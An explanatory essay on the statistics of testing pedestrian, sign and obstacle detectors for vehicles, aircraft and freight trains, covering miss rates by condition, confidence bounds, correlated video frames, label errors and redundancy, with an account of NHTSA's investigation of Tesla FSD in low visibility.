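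The pass criterion is also lenient in rain. The researchers used the dry-road stopping distance throughout, although their formula gives about 50.7 metres for a car on wet asphalt at the same speed with a one-second reaction time. Because rain can both make a sign harder to detect and require the car to detect it sooner, a test that includes only the first effect understates the risk.

The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign twice, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the average score rose above 0.75 at 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, it stayed near zero until after the car had passed its stopping distance of 19 metres. These runs confirm that detections can arrive late or drop out on a real road. The researchers report no variation in weather, so the runs provide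 no evidence about its effect.

### Using a breakdown by condition

With separate miss rates, an operator can recalculate the overall rate for another place without repeating the test. If the delivery company moves its vans to a northern city in winter, where they meet only 30% of their pedestrians in daylight, the expected miss rate is 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 8% = 5.75%.

This works only if the miss rate within each condition stays the same. If the 8% was measured on streets lit to 20 lux, it doesn't apply to unlit country roads. In the earlier braking tests by Kidd and Spivey, the Mazda slowed much less for a dummy in black clothes without street lighting than with it. Engineers should split a condition further wherever the miss rate is likely to differ within it. A new country may also require new tests for differences that no weather category captures, such as unfamiliar traffic signals.

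A breakdown can also expose combinations that nobody has tested. Suppose a carmaker reports that it tested a detector "by day, at night and in rain" on 10,000 pedestrians:

| Condition | Pedestrians tested | Miss rate | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 8,000 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Wet day | 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Dry night | 1,000 | 8% | 30% |
| Wet night | 0 | unknown | 10% |

The carmaker's description is true, but the test included no wet nights. The three tested conditions contribute 0.25% + 0.1% + 2.4% = 2.75% to the overall miss rate. If the detector misses 8% of pedestrians on wet nights, the total is 3.55%, and if it misses 30%, the total is 5.75%. Without a test or an argument that limits the unknown rate, the only safe upper limit is 12.75%, which assumes that the detector misses everyone on wet nights. Separate totals for "night" and "rain" would have hidden this gap, so the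 report has to list the combinations of conditions.

Reporting measured conditions makes a test repeatable. If a supplier reports a 1% miss rate "in rain" and a customer finds 4%, neither can tell whether the detector has become worse or the customer's rain was heavier. If the supplier also reports the rain rate, light level and speed, the customer can recreate the test and find out.

### Limits on use, and whether the car recognises them

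If the miss rate in some condition is too high, the manufacturer can exclude that condition from the ODD. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in fog and 0.5% otherwise, and 5% of encounters happen in fog. The overall miss rate is about 2%. If the car never drives itself in fog, the miss rate for the remaining encounters is 0.5%. But if the car recognises fog in only half of the foggy encounters, it still drives itself in the other half, and the miss rate while it drives itself is about 1.3%. Recognising fog is itself a perception task with its own miss rate, which the claim should include.

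NHTSA is investigating this kind of failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver must constantly supervise. Its software should detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the agency takes this step when it has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant.

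By then, the investigation covered nine crashes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. The agency also describes crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had updated the warning software after the fatal crash, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

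On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the American site Electrek. In October, Digital Trends described the investigation as ongoing, and NHTSA has not established that the vehicles have a defect.

Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would also require the distance that FSD drove in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so the count may also be incomplete. A manufacturer that doesn't record the conditions of each drive can't calculate the operational profile or the failure rate in each condition.

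### Too many combinations to test

The obvious objection is that nobody can test every combination of conditions. The NIST study needed 972 scenarios for one sign, one speed and only three levels of each weather setting. With five levels, it would have needed 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500. Vassilev and colleagues call this growth a fundamental limitation of their design because it prevented them from testing more factors or finer steps.

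Engineers can instead decide which conditions deserve attention first. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a protocol called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), where a slice is a named subset of the data, such as "night" or "partly hidden by a vehicle". Each slice receives a weight according to four factors:

weight ∝ severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance

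Severity is the potential harm of a miss, exposure is how plausible the condition is in the ODD, and detectability is how easily the system should cope with it. Overreliance is the risk that a good average score leads people to trust the system too much in that condition. The weights are engineering judgements, not measurements. The initial list of slices came from a language model, and Hüger reviewed and shortened it.

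Software then tags each image with its slices and adds up the weights. In the demonstration, occlusion by a vehicle has a weight of 0.23, night 0.19, a small or distant pedestrian 0.15, glare 0.11, a crowd 0.08 and motion blur 0.05. An image of a crowd with a distant pedestrian and someone behind a car scores 0.08 + 0.15 + 0.23 = 0.46. Engineers examine the images with the highest totals. The final report gives the results for each slice and states which slices had too few images to support a conclusion.

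Hüger tried this on 1,000 street images with a small public detector, allowing close examination of 200 images. An examined image counted as a success if it belonged to at least one risk slice and contained at least one missed pedestrian. The success rate was 34.0% for 200 random images, 35.0% for images chosen by a simple set of hand-written rules, and 98.5% for the 200 images with the highest risk scores.

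Most of that improvement follows from how the measure works. Only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to any risk slice, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 73 of them. In the random sample, 68 images both belonged to a risk slice and showed someone the detector missed. If the sample did contain about 73 risk-slice images, the detector missed someone in roughly 93% of them, compared with 98.5% in the ranked set. The ranking favored images from the chosen slices, but the experiment provides much weaker evidence that it found images on which the detector was more likely to fail.

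Another problem with the tags is that those for distant pedestrians, occlusion and crowds come from a detector's own output, so an image in which it finds nobody receives none of them. An image in which the detector misses every pedestrian may therefore have a risk score of zero. This helps explain why the detector missed 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in the random images but only 87.3% in the supposedly riskier ones. Hüger says that these figures describe what the audit found and are not unbiased estimates of performance. They should not be used as miss rates in the weighted sum.

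Ranking can't create missing data either. The 1,000 images included only two tagged as night and three tagged as glare. The ranked set included both night images but none of the glare images. An image with glare alone scores 0.11, while the pool's 249 images of small or distant pedestrians each scored at least 0.15 and were more than enough to fill the budget. Hüger suggests combining the ranking with a minimum quota for each slice and a random control sample.

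The quotas would help the audit cover every slice that has images, and a random sample within each slice could provide the miss rates for the weighted sum. Neither would help much with the night slice until someone had collected more than two images for it.

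## How many tests a stated rate needs

Two night images are too few to estimate a miss rate. Even 1,000 encounters without a miss would not be enough to confirm the claim that a braking system "detects 99.9% of visible pedestrians." That claim allows one miss per 1,000 encounters, but a system that misses 0.2% of pedestrians, twice the permitted share, would still pass the test about 14% of the time.

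### A test without a miss

Suppose that a system misses a share p of pedestrians and that the encounters are independent, so a miss in one makes a miss in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the system detects all n pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers choose n so that a system exactly at the permitted limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

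For a detection rate of 99.9%, p is 0.001 and the test needs 2,995 encounters without a miss. For 99.99%, it needs 29,956. The number of encounters needed is approximately 3/p.

The 95% describes the test method, not the share of passing systems that meet the limit. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the two can differ. Suppose manufacturers test 100 systems, of which 20 meet the limit. If half of the good systems and 5% of the bad ones pass, 10 good systems and 4 bad ones reach the market. About 29% of the released systems then miss the limit, although every one passed a test at 95% confidence. The calculation assumes the bad systems are only slightly worse than the limit, since much worse ones would rarely pass.

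The zero-miss test also rejects many good systems. A system with a miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. Even a system with a miss rate of 0.01% would fail about one test in four.

### Allowing some misses

A longer test can tolerate a few misses. The Clopper–Pearson bound, also called the exact binomial bound, gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result. After k misses in n trials, it is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%:

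Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials are misses. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the zero-miss bound. To support a detection rate of 99.9% at 95% confidence, a test needs the following number of encounters:

| Misses in the test | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 7,752 |

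The carmaker has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 2,995 encounters and extends the test to 4,742 after a single miss, it gives the system a second chance. A system exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The same bound applies to the hypothetical traffic-light detector that found 960 of 1,000 lights at a threshold of 0.5. Its 40 misses support a detection rate of at least 94.8% at 95% confidence. To support a claim of at least 96% at the same confidence, the detector could have missed no more than 29 of the 1,000 lights.

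### What 348 pedestrians can show

Most of the detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained found all 348 clearly visible pedestrians within stopping distance. If the 348 were independent trials, the zero-miss bound would be

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/348) = 0.86%

A perfect result on this group therefore supports a detection rate of only about 99.1%. For the detectors that missed one person, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1.36%. A claim of 99.9% detection would need almost nine times as many people, with no misses.

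Feifel and colleagues chose each detector's threshold on the same 348 people they tested it on. This generally weakens a bound on the miss rate, but not when the chosen threshold misses nobody. At the threshold where a detector's true miss rate is 0.86%, it has a 5% chance of finding all 348 people. Any higher threshold keeps fewer boxes, so it can find everyone only if this one does too. The chance that at least one threshold with a worse miss rate finds everyone is therefore still no more than 5%. This argument would not apply to a threshold chosen for another reason, such as the best balance between recall and precision.

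It also doesn't account for how the network was chosen. Feifel and colleagues saved several versions during training and kept the one with the lowest log-average miss rate on the "reasonable" subset of the same validation images. Many of the 348 people are presumably in that subset, so the chosen version may detect them better than it would detect other people. If so, the data support a weaker claim than 0.86%, but the published results aren't enough to work out how much weaker.

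### Video frames as evidence

Successive video frames show almost the same scene, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. At 30 frames a second, a car records 29,956 frames in less than 17 minutes, but those frames are not 29,956 independent tests.

Berk and colleagues explain that sensor errors violate two assumptions of the usual formulas. Errors are not independent, because a low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object can affect a sensor for several seconds and cause a run of errors. The error rate is also not constant, because it changes with the weather over minutes or hours. Random sampling solves the problem of a changing rate, because each encounter drawn at random from all use has the same overall chance of a miss. It also helps with the lack of independence, provided that testers draw whole encounters and not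 every frame of a few drives.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If a sample consists of clips with m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same clip, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. Take 300 clips of 100 frames with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 30,000 frames are worth about 594 independent ones. Without a miss, 30,000 independent frames would support a detection rate of 99.99% per frame, but 594 support only about 99.5%. (The design effect strictly describes the precision of an average, so its use in the zero-miss formula is an approximation.)

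A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. In the invented test-track example, with 100 encounters of 60 images each, most of the misses fell in 40 of the encounters. Comparing the variation between and within encounters gives a ρ of about 0.48, so the 6,000 images carry only about as much information as 200 independent ones.

Longer clips hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.5 a clip of any length counts as at most two independent frames. Doubling the clip length to 200 frames raises the effective number of frames from 594 to 597, while doubling the number of clips to 600 raises it to 1,188.

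Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test without misses. They can use a value from an earlier test, or count clips instead of frames. If none of the 300 clips contains a miss, the zero-miss bound supports the claim that fewer than 1% of such clips contain one, whatever the correlation between frames. The clips must still be independent of one another, which is doubtful if they all come from the same few drives.

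### Wrong labels

A test of a 99.9% claim also requires labels that are wrong less often than the detector. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI and found that at least 18% were missing or inaccurate. Two groups of three annotators searched for unmarked people. Eleven people then judged whether each box showed a real human, and eleven judged whether the person was walking, running or standing, with extra votes where they disagreed.

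Missing labels can hide a detector's misses. Suppose a detector finds all 3,000 labelled pedestrians in a test, but the labellers overlooked another 30, of whom the detector missed 10. The test would show no misses, although the true miss rate is 10 in 3,030, or 0.33%. Labellers and detectors could plausibly miss the same objects, because the rechecked KITTI labels include many additional small objects, which also tend to be difficult for detectors.

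Extra labels have the opposite effect. If a labeller marks a statue as a pedestrian and the detector correctly ignores it, the program records a miss, and a single such error fails a zero-miss test. As with judgements of visibility, testers who check the label behind each reported miss should also recheck a random sample of the other images, because reviewing only the misses can only improve the detector's result.

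Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods that look for label errors by comparing existing labels with a detector's output. Even the best missed up to 66% of the errors. These methods suggest a missing label only where the detector found something, so they cannot flag a person whom both the labeller and the detector overlooked. Such omissions make a safety claim too optimistic. Checking with a different detector, or with another sensor such as lidar, would probably reveal some of these people.

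### Reused test sets and many claims

Even perfect labels lose value when developers use them repeatedly. Suppose a team trains 44 detectors, each with a true miss rate of 0.86%, and tests them all on the same 348 independent pedestrians. Each detector has a 5% chance of detecting all of them. If the detectors' results were independent, the chance that at least one had a perfect score would be 90%. The team could then select that detector and report its score.

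The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of attempts. With 44 detectors, each must pass at the level of 0.05/44, or about 0.11%, and the bound for a perfect result rises from 0.86% to 1.9%. The correction works even if the results are related, but it requires a complete count of the attempts. Developers who have adjusted a network for months after looking at its test scores cannot supply one. The better remedy is a fresh test set that nobody opens until the network and threshold are final.

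Claims about many slices of the data raise a similar problem. A carmaker that wants to support a 99.9% rate in each of 20 conditions needs 2,995 encounters without a miss per condition, or 59,900 in total. If it reports whichever conditions pass, a system slightly worse than the limit in all 20 has a 64% chance of passing at least one. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of a false pass by 20 for each condition brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but raises the requirement to 5,989 encounters per condition, or 119,780 in total.

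The correction is unnecessary if the carmaker claims success only when all 20 conditions pass. A false claim would require the system to pass in a condition where its miss rate is too high, and the chance of that is already at most 5%. However, this rule can also reject good systems. A system with a miss rate of 0.01% in every condition would pass all 20 zero-miss tests only about once in 400 attempts. Plans that allow a few misses per condition are therefore more practical, although they need even more encounters.

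### The Hoeffding bound

Some engineers calculate sample sizes with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any measurement with a fixed minimum and maximum. For n independent samples, it limits the chance that the measured average differs from the true one by more than a tolerance ε:

P(|true − measured| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to a permitted failure probability δ and solving for n gives

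n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies this to a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The tolerance is 0.012, half the gap between the miss rate per image required in the test (0.1) and the highest rate the system could tolerate (0.124). With a failure probability of 0.001, the formula gives 26,393 samples.

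Pai calls this a pessimistic worst case and notes that other methods, such as the normal approximation to the binomial, can require fewer samples. For a miss rate near 10%, that approximation gives about 6,800 samples. Results vary much less at a miss rate of 10% than at 50%, where they vary most, but Hoeffding's inequality requires enough samples for the 50% case whatever the actual rate.

The gap is far wider for rare misses. To support a 99.9% detection rate at 95% confidence when no misses are observed, the one-sided Hoeffding bound requires about 1.5 million trials, 500 times as many as the binomial bound. The Hoeffding requirement grows with the square of 1/ε, whereas the zero-miss binomial requirement grows in proportion to 1/p. Hoeffding's inequality is useful for quantities such as the overlap of boxes, which can take any value from 0 to 1. It has no advantage for a simple count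 of hits and misses, because both bounds require independent trials.

Pai acknowledges that the images from an approaching aircraft are not independent. The warning system examines 12 images per approach. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the design effect would be 6.5, and it would take about 14,300 approaches to gather as much evidence as 26,393 independent images would provide.

Pai also suggests that the formula can determine the size of the training set, which seems wrong. The inequality in this form applies to a network fixed before sampling, but training fits the network to its samples. A bound for training data must also account for all the networks that training could have produced.

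### Choosing which images to label

Careful labelling is slow. Penquitt and colleagues' recheck took about 125 seconds of annotators' time per box. At that rate, labelling 2,995 pedestrians would take about 104 hours, and labelling 29,956 would take more than 1,000 hours.

A car company may have millions of unlabelled images from ordinary driving, and it can save effort by labelling the most informative ones first. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 images look difficult, and that the detector misses a person in 20% of those and in 1% of the other 9,000. A random sample of 200 would contain about 6 images with a miss. If testers instead label 100 difficult images and 100 easy ones, they can expect about 21. The raw rate of 21 in 200 would be far too high, so they weight each group by its share of the pool, as with test conditions, and get the correct overall rate of 2.9%.

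Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compare eight sampling methods, several of which vary the chance of selection from image to image. A typical estimate of the failure rate is

(1/n) Σ zᵢ / (Nπᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if the network is wrong on the i-th selected image and 0 otherwise, πᵢ is that image's chance of selection at each draw, and N is the size of the pool. An image with a tenth of the average chance of selection counts ten times as much as an image with the average chance. The selection chances are based on a quantity that should be related to failure, such as the network's confidence score or a measure of how unusual the image is for the network.

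The sampling methods were tested on 11 networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs or predicted steering angles. With 200 labels, simple random sampling exposed an average of 14.6 errors on the digits, while one confidence-based method exposed 69.8. Most methods estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling did, so their main benefit was finding more errors for developers to study.

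Two of the eight methods gave worse estimates. One of them occasionally gave very inaccurate estimates when the network was wrong about an image with high confidence, because such an image was unlikely to be selected and so had a large weight. In some cases, this method's estimates were less accurate with 800 labels than with 50.

Confident errors would be a serious concern for a pedestrian detector because, as with Hüger's risk tags, an image in which it misses everyone may not stand out as difficult. Testers should therefore select images partly by something other than the detector's output, such as the time of day or a second sensor, and give every image some chance of selection. The networks in the experiments were wrong on about 5% to 43% of the classification images. A budget of 200 labels can't confirm a much lower miss rate, such as 0.1%, since even 200 random trials without a miss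 support only an upper limit of about 1.5%.

### Bayesian estimates

Berk and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods, which start with a probability distribution for the unknown miss rate (the prior) and update it with each result. This gives a direct statement about the system, such as "there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 0.1%". If testers start by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, they need 2,994 encounters without a miss to reach that conclusion, one fewer than before.

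A more favourable prior reduces the number of tests needed. If the carmaker counts an earlier version's record as 1,000 encounters without a miss, 1,994 new ones are enough. Because this assumption replaces a third of the required encounters, an assessor should ask whether the old record still applies to a retrained network.

Subjective logic is a way to calculate with such estimates while keeping track of how much evidence supports them. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use it to evaluate quantitative safety requirements for machine-learning functions. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton criticise single figures such as recall because they give only a partial and indirect picture of the risk. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* describes an example from their work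 in which a measured recall of 98% falls to a conservative estimate of 96%, and to about 95% after allowing for the model's calibration. The second reduction is harder to justify statistically, since the detection rate at a fixed threshold doesn't depend on whether the scores are calibrated.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate estimate for each situation, such as fog at dawn. If a detector has found r people and missed s in a situation, then

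belief = r / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

expected detection rate = belief + a × uncertainty

The value a is the detection rate assumed before any evidence, normally 0.5. If the car's situation is uncertain, the method splits each result among the possible situations by probability. With an 80% probability of rain and 20% of dry weather, a miss adds 0.8 misses to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count.

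They tried the method on a YOLOv12 detector with images from BDD100K:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled rate looks precise but does not show the fog result. Changing a from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the fog estimate from 21.7% to 28.3% and barely affects the clear-day estimate. In the most extreme case, the test contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method then gives an expected rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is clearly too uncertain to rely on.

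When Herd and colleagues recombined all the situations, the expected rate stayed at 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21 times the pooled value because some situations had few tests and knowledge of how often each occurs was limited. In subjective logic, that uncertainty is equivalent to having roughly 1,150 observations instead of about 24,650, which would make an interval around the estimate about 4.6 times as wide.

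These figures are useful for deciding where to test next, but they are not safety limits. By the exact binomial bound, finding 5 of 22 people in fog supports only a detection rate of at least 9%, far below the expected 25%. Herd and colleagues treat each person in a situation as a trial with the same chance of a miss, but acknowledge that failures may cluster, for example among people in dark clothing at night. The 22 people could come from only a few images, in which case even 9% would be too high.

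### Testing by clusters of inputs

People choose categories such as "fog at dawn", but a neural network may treat two foggy images very differently. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead derive their categories from the trained network. Their example is obstacle detection for freight trains with no staff on board. They analyse the network's layers mathematically to divide all possible input images into clusters and equivalence classes. A statistical test based on these classes estimates the remaining probability of error, with an upper confidence limit.

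This approach lets testers show that their images have exercised the whole network, whereas a large random test might use some parts thousands of times and others never. But the categories depend on the trained network, so developers would presumably have to derive them again after retraining. Covering every category also doesn't show how often trains encounter each one, and the error rate in use depends on those frequencies.

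Peleska and colleagues calculate that a camera-only system of this kind could have fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour on freight trains at up to 120 km/h. Testing this directly would take about 30 million hours without a failure. They instead calculate the rate from a design that combines three subsystems, each with two channels, and goes to a safe state unless all three agree.

The result depends on the channels failing independently. Two independent detectors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would both miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. Testers could then check each detector with 2,995 trials instead of checking the pair with about 3 million. But if dense fog blinds both detectors in one encounter in 10,000, they fail together at least 100 times as often as calculated. A test of 2,995 encounters would have a 74% chance of including no such fog. Berk and colleagues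 likewise find that testing groups of car sensors that decide by majority vote is feasible when the dependence between the sensors' errors is weak.

### Conditions absent from the sample

If a condition makes up a fraction f of all use, the chance that a random sample of n encounters contains no example of it is (1 − f)ⁿ, the same formula as for a test without a miss. A sample of 2,995 therefore has about a 95% chance of including a condition that makes up 0.1% of use. If the encounters are a random sample of all use, the zero-miss bound already allows for rarer conditions that are missing from the sample, because their combined effect on the overall miss rate is probably small.

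Test data rarely come from such a sample. If a carmaker records only in summer, its data will contain no snow, and recording ten times as many summer encounters will not change that. No weighting, Bayesian update or design effect can supply the missing results. Herd and colleagues say their combined estimate does not account for conditions that nobody has encountered or thought of. With three million summer encounters and no misses, the carmaker could support a detection rate of 99.9999% for summer but would still have no measured rate for snow.

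## From a rate per image to a rate per encounter

Benchmarks usually score single images, but a safety claim needs a rate per encounter. Recording thousands of whole encounters is expensive, so engineers try to calculate the rate per encounter from the rate per image. The accuracy of this simple calculation depends on how often a detector that has just missed an object misses it again in the next image.

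### A no-entry sign in twelve images

Pai works through the calculation for the camera system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The design comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pai starts with the permitted risk for the aircraft and works down to the detector.

Aviation rules limit how often each kind of failure may occur, according to how serious its effects are. A missing warning counts as "minor" because the pilots are watching for signs themselves, and the limit for minor failures is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Several faults can suppress the warning, so the engineers divide the permitted failures among them with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine. They allot 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the detector misses. An aircraft passes an average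 of two relevant signs per flight, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states the limit per taxi operation, but after the halving it is effectively a limit per sign, equal to one missed sign in 5,000.

The detector has to start finding the sign from 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's assumed three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to brake. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, and the detector processes 12 images in that time. The software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of the 12, in any order.

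The system therefore fails if 7 or more of the 12 images are misses. If every image has the same miss rate p and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

This reaches the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which gives

792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ + 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

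This is a quarter of the limit. By this calculation, a detector that misses the sign in one image out of ten leaves only one sign in 20,000 unreported.

The permitted miss rate depends on the confirmation rule. If the rule required 5 hits, the detector could miss the sign in about 17% of images, but if it required 7, the detector could miss it in only about 8%. Requiring fewer hits makes false warnings more likely. Pai leaves false positives to later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

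Dmitriev and colleagues chose 5 hits and a miss rate of up to 0.19. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial well only when misses are rare. Under the binomial formula, their values leave about 4 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed, twice the limit Pai uses.

### Signs that the detector never finds

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show almost the same view. A trained network of this kind is also deterministic, so it gives the same output for the same image. If a sign is faded or half covered by snow, whatever made the detector miss it in the first image is probably still there in the twelfth.

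In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European aviation regulator EASA and the software company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) explain when errors in successive images are independent. Some errors depend on details so small that changing a single pixel may correct them, and these are unlikely to carry over to the next image. Other errors occur because the network had too little training data for the situation or because the task is harder there, and these tend to recur in successive images. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to check the average error separately for different parts of the operating conditions.

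A hypothetical detector shows how much this matters. It misses 5% of signs in every image they appear in. It misses each of the other signs in about 5.3% of images, independently from one image to the next. Its miss rate per image is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.1, which is the rate Pai requires.

| | Independent misses | 5% of signs never found |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate per image | 10% | 10% |
| Approaches with no misses | 28% | 50% |
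| Approaches with 1 to 6 misses | 72% | 45% |
| Approaches with 7 to 12 misses (sign not confirmed) | 0.005% | 5% |

The invented detector fails to report 5% of signs, which is 250 times the permitted share and 1,000 times what the binomial formula predicts. But it has more approaches without a miss, so someone who watched only ten might well prefer it.

Even if the detector found the other signs in every image, it would still fail on the 5%. It can meet the limit only if the signs it never finds make up fewer than one in 5,000.

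### What a rate per image can establish

Pai's reply to the problem of dependent images is that the binomial model serves only to set the requirements. Testers have to verify all the requirements on realistic, correlated image sequences, including the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The invented detector would pass the per-image test but fail the per-operation limit, so the complete procedure would catch it.

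This is a fair defence of the procedure, but it means the per-image requirement does not replace a test of whole approaches. Testers need about 15,000 approaches without a failure to confirm the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly with 95% confidence.

Another of Pai's requirements allows misses in at most 18.7% of the 12 images, which means two images. If testers applied this limit to every approach, it would also expose signs that the detector never finds. However, it would reject good detectors too, because a detector with independent misses at the permitted 10% rate would miss more than two images in 11% of its approaches.

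Without the independence assumption, the same miss rate per image is consistent with a wide range of failure rates per approach. Every failed approach contains at least 7 misses in 12 images, so the share of approaches that fail is at most 12/7 of the miss rate per image. With a miss rate of 10%, that share could be anywhere from zero to 17%. Guaranteeing the limit of one failed approach in 5,000 this way would require a miss rate per image below about 0.012%, more than 800 times lower than the 10% that Pai requires.

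A system can also score poorly without failing. For example, a detector that misses exactly 6 images in every approach has a miss rate of 50% but still confirms every sign.

Testers can do much better if they group the images by approach and report how many of the 12 in each were hits. An approach with fewer than 6 hits counts as failed. A benchmark of unrelated single images cannot provide this information, however many images it contains.

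### Six detectors on a freight train

Engineers can also reduce misses by adding detectors. The calculation of the benefit has the same form as Pai's, with detectors in place of images, and it assumes that the detectors fail independently.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies it to the unstaffed freight trains that Peleska and colleagues studied. The design is the same, with three modules that each have one channel using a neural network and another using conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. If the voting logic works, an obstacle goes unreported only when all six channels miss it.

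The calculation takes four steps:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues chose this as an example and note that published systems do not get below 2%.
2. Both channels of a module miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
3. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
4. The train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice in 24 hours. The hazard rate is therefore 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

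The permitted rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a value that Gleirscher and colleagues consider adequate because a freight train carries few people. The calculated rate is almost 300 times lower. A single module would have a hazard rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 1,000 times the limit. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs.)

The 4% comes from reports on how well software classifies images, and the calculation applies it once per obstacle. A real train would take many images of an obstacle as it approached. If the misses were independent from image to image, a channel would miss far fewer than 4% of obstacles. If a channel that missed an obstacle in one image kept missing it for the whole approach, 4% might be about right.

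Gleirscher and colleagues give several reasons to expect independent failures. The channels have their own cameras, processors and power supplies, and do not communicate with each other. Fog, snow or a sandstorm could affect every camera at once, but Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless and stop the train.

They also propose a statistical test for the image-processing software. For each test image, the testers identify the pixels each channel based its answer on and check whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

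This test seems too indirect to support the calculation. Two channels might use different parts of an image and still both miss a grey boulder on grey gravel. To show that failures are independent, testers would have to compare the channels' failures directly. A test that finds no relationship may also have had too little data to detect one.

Obstacles that every channel misses would dominate the result even if they were very rare. If all six channels miss the same one obstacle in 1,000, the hazard rate is 2/24 × 10⁻³ = 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, over 800 times the limit. To stay within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, such obstacles must be rarer than about one in 830,000.

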